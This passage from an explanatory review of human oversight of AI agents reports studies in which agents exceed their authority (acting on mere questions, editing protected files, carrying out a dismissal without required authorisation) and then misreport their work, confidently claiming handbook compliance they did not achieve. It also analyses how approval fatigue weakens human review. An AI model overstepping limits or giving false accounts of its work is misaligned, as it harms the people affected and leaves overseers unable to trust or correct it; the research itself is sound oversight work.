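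Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. These rates imply that agents consulted the user in only about a third of runs. Asking may make agents less likely to exceed their authority, but the comparison can't establish that, because agents may ask more often when the limits of their authority are obvious.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model continue as the user. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, and never requested a change. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. Across all the tests, about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score for overstepping,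 so the problem was concentrated in a minority of cases.

When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited changes to a protected file, two of the three models stopped making them, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

### Following the company's rules

At work, the rule about who may approve something is often in a handbook rather than in the request. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow such rules in 65 office tasks, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A program checks that the agent did what the handbook requires and nothing it forbids. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of runs in July 2026, and the best from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Newer models have since replaced both.

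An agent fails a run if it misses any one of about 13 criteria. Allowing one miss raises Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a limit on what the agent could do, so this looser standard would pass runs with the failures that matter most for safety.

In one task, a vice-president orders an immediate dismissal, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined, including one in which it looked for the authorisation and noted that there was none. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted an expense that a junior analyst had approved for themselves, then told the finance controller that every large item had documented approval.

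In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a lab result one day out of date. It never opened the result, but reported that it had processed the case strictly according to procedure. An approver who reads only the agent's summary would have no reason to look further.

None of these three benchmarks can show whether agents treat silence as consent, or how hard they would press someone for a reply. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user answers whenever the agent asks, and Lim and Neo's user keeps talking. HANDBOOK.md has no simulated user, and its instructions tell the agent not to ask for clarification. HAS-Bench has the same limitation. GPT-4.1 had a perfect record there when it could ask for control, but its partner always answered. The closest evidence comes from CoworkerBench,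 where agents sometimes asked the right person and then went ahead without waiting for the reply.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users had to approve each action by default but could let the agent run without approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

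Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

When the supervisor leaves, an agent that needs approval stops at its next request, while an agent that relies on someone to interrupt it keeps going. A company whose staff switch from approving actions to interrupting them may therefore be just as safe while they are watching but much less safe when they are away.

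Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest. By a model's classification, 35% of its stops were to have the user choose between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so frequent questions don't prove good judgement.

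### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to grant approval requests without reading them when there are many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. Such reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report ordinary approvals.

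Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from a controlled test of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

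The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the study in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on several of its plans. Even so, real developers could reject dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did and still approve most of them.

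Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operators are when they are most needed, because they lose the skills and awareness to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and add that approvers' fatigue could also affect training. If developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, they may train agents to write confident summaries that tired people approve without thinking.

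Some may object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as the work proceeds. They predict the feedback loop by argument and did not test it in an experiment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so there is little direct evidence about how much approvers' skills decline at work.

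### When more requests catch fewer mistakes

Sending an extra request gives a person the chance to catch another mistake, but it also uses up attention that other requests need. If *n* is the number of requests, the expected number of dangerous actions caught is

$$\text{caught}(n) = D(n)\,\bar r(n)$$

where *D(n)* is the number of dangerous actions among the requests and *r̄(n)* is the average chance that the person notices one.

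Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything up to a certain number of requests and then becomes less reliable. With a limit of 25, the chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *ℓ* is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - 25)\big)$$

It falls by two percentage points with each request after the 25th and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

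Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. Software ranks the actions by risk and sends the riskiest for approval as they come up. The second column contains invented figures for how well the software ranks the actions, and the last column shows the result if it chose them at random.

| Requests sent | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Caught | Caught if chosen at random |
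|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Increasing the number of requests from 50 to 100 sends the reviewer one more dangerous action, but the reviewer becomes so much less reliable that the number caught falls from 7.0 to 5.0. In the random column, the number caught never falls as requests increase, so sending fewer requests helps only if the software can tell which actions are risky.

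Turan found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 coding actions, most of them dangerous. With a limit of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real people.

A late approver is also more likely to be tired. Suppose 25 requests arrive each working day. An officer who handles them daily never exceeds the limit and catches every dangerous action, while one who handles them only on Tuesdays and Fridays faces 50 requests on Tuesday and 75 on Friday, and catches about 75% of dangerous actions over the week. An evaluation that models delay and fatigue separately would miss this effect.

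The model's fresh reviewer is unrealistically reliable. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so sending fewer requests of the same kind might prevent the fall to 5% but wouldn't make oversight reliable. The requests also have to be easier to judge. In normal use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans.

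### Fewer requests, safe defaults and undo

The usual remedy is to ask for approval only when an action could do real damage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents read freely and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's files, and always before submitting a job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar graded approach in OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to confirm consequential actions, requires active supervision on sensitive websites, and declines some tasks. Neither source reports how many mistakes these rules prevent.

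There is better evidence for having software check actions first. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents going too far, missing 17%. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval as the user's consent.

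Asking once and remembering the answer also reduces the number of requests. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval can become outdated if the task ends or the user's instructions change. Permission to pay a supplier should therefore cover a fixed amount and end with the purchase. The interviews with practitioners also suggest that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the same decision made automatically in future.

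A safe default determines what happens when nobody answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for agents that cannot ask a person, in which the software ends the run after repeated blocked actions. Stopping isn't safe for every task, as the missed booking window shows. The user should therefore choose the default at the start, for example by authorising the agent to extend the supplier's quote but not to accept it.

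Agents need less advance approval when their actions can be undone. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make eight requests per thousand actions. But the estimate relies on a model's classification of the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo. Someone also has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. If an agent orders the wrong machine on Friday and the manager returns after the cancellation period, it is too late to cancel the order.

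A company can also test its approvers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted mistakes that the software blocks from taking effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed mistakes as a sign that an approver may need a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

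### People who never agreed to take part

Approval protects the person who gives it, but an agent's actions also affect people who were never asked. For example, the manager can approve twenty follow-up emails to the supplier's sales representative, who has to read them but didn't choose to deal with an agent and can't change its settings.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that came to involve other people. It uses "non-user" for someone who doesn't operate the assistant but whose information enters it, or who encounters its output or actions. An assistant can reach non-users through its user's files, by recording in a shared room, or by acting on the user's behalf.

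The risks the review describes include assistants that reveal one person's stored information to another, draw sensitive conclusions about non-users, or treat someone else's words as the user's own. The last of these also undermines approval, because an agent transcribing a call could record the supplier's "go ahead" as the manager's decision.

These studies can't show how common such harm is, because Chen and colleagues included only work that linked an identifiable risk to an assistant involving other people. The studies still justify checking for it. A test could count the messages each outsider receives and check whether the agent stops when someone asks it to, whether it passes on private information, and whether it records who gave each approval.

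The simulated supplier would need goals of its own for this to work. If it exists only to supply a price, it will never object to a tenth reminder, and an agent that sends ten reminders will get the same score as one that sends a single reminder.
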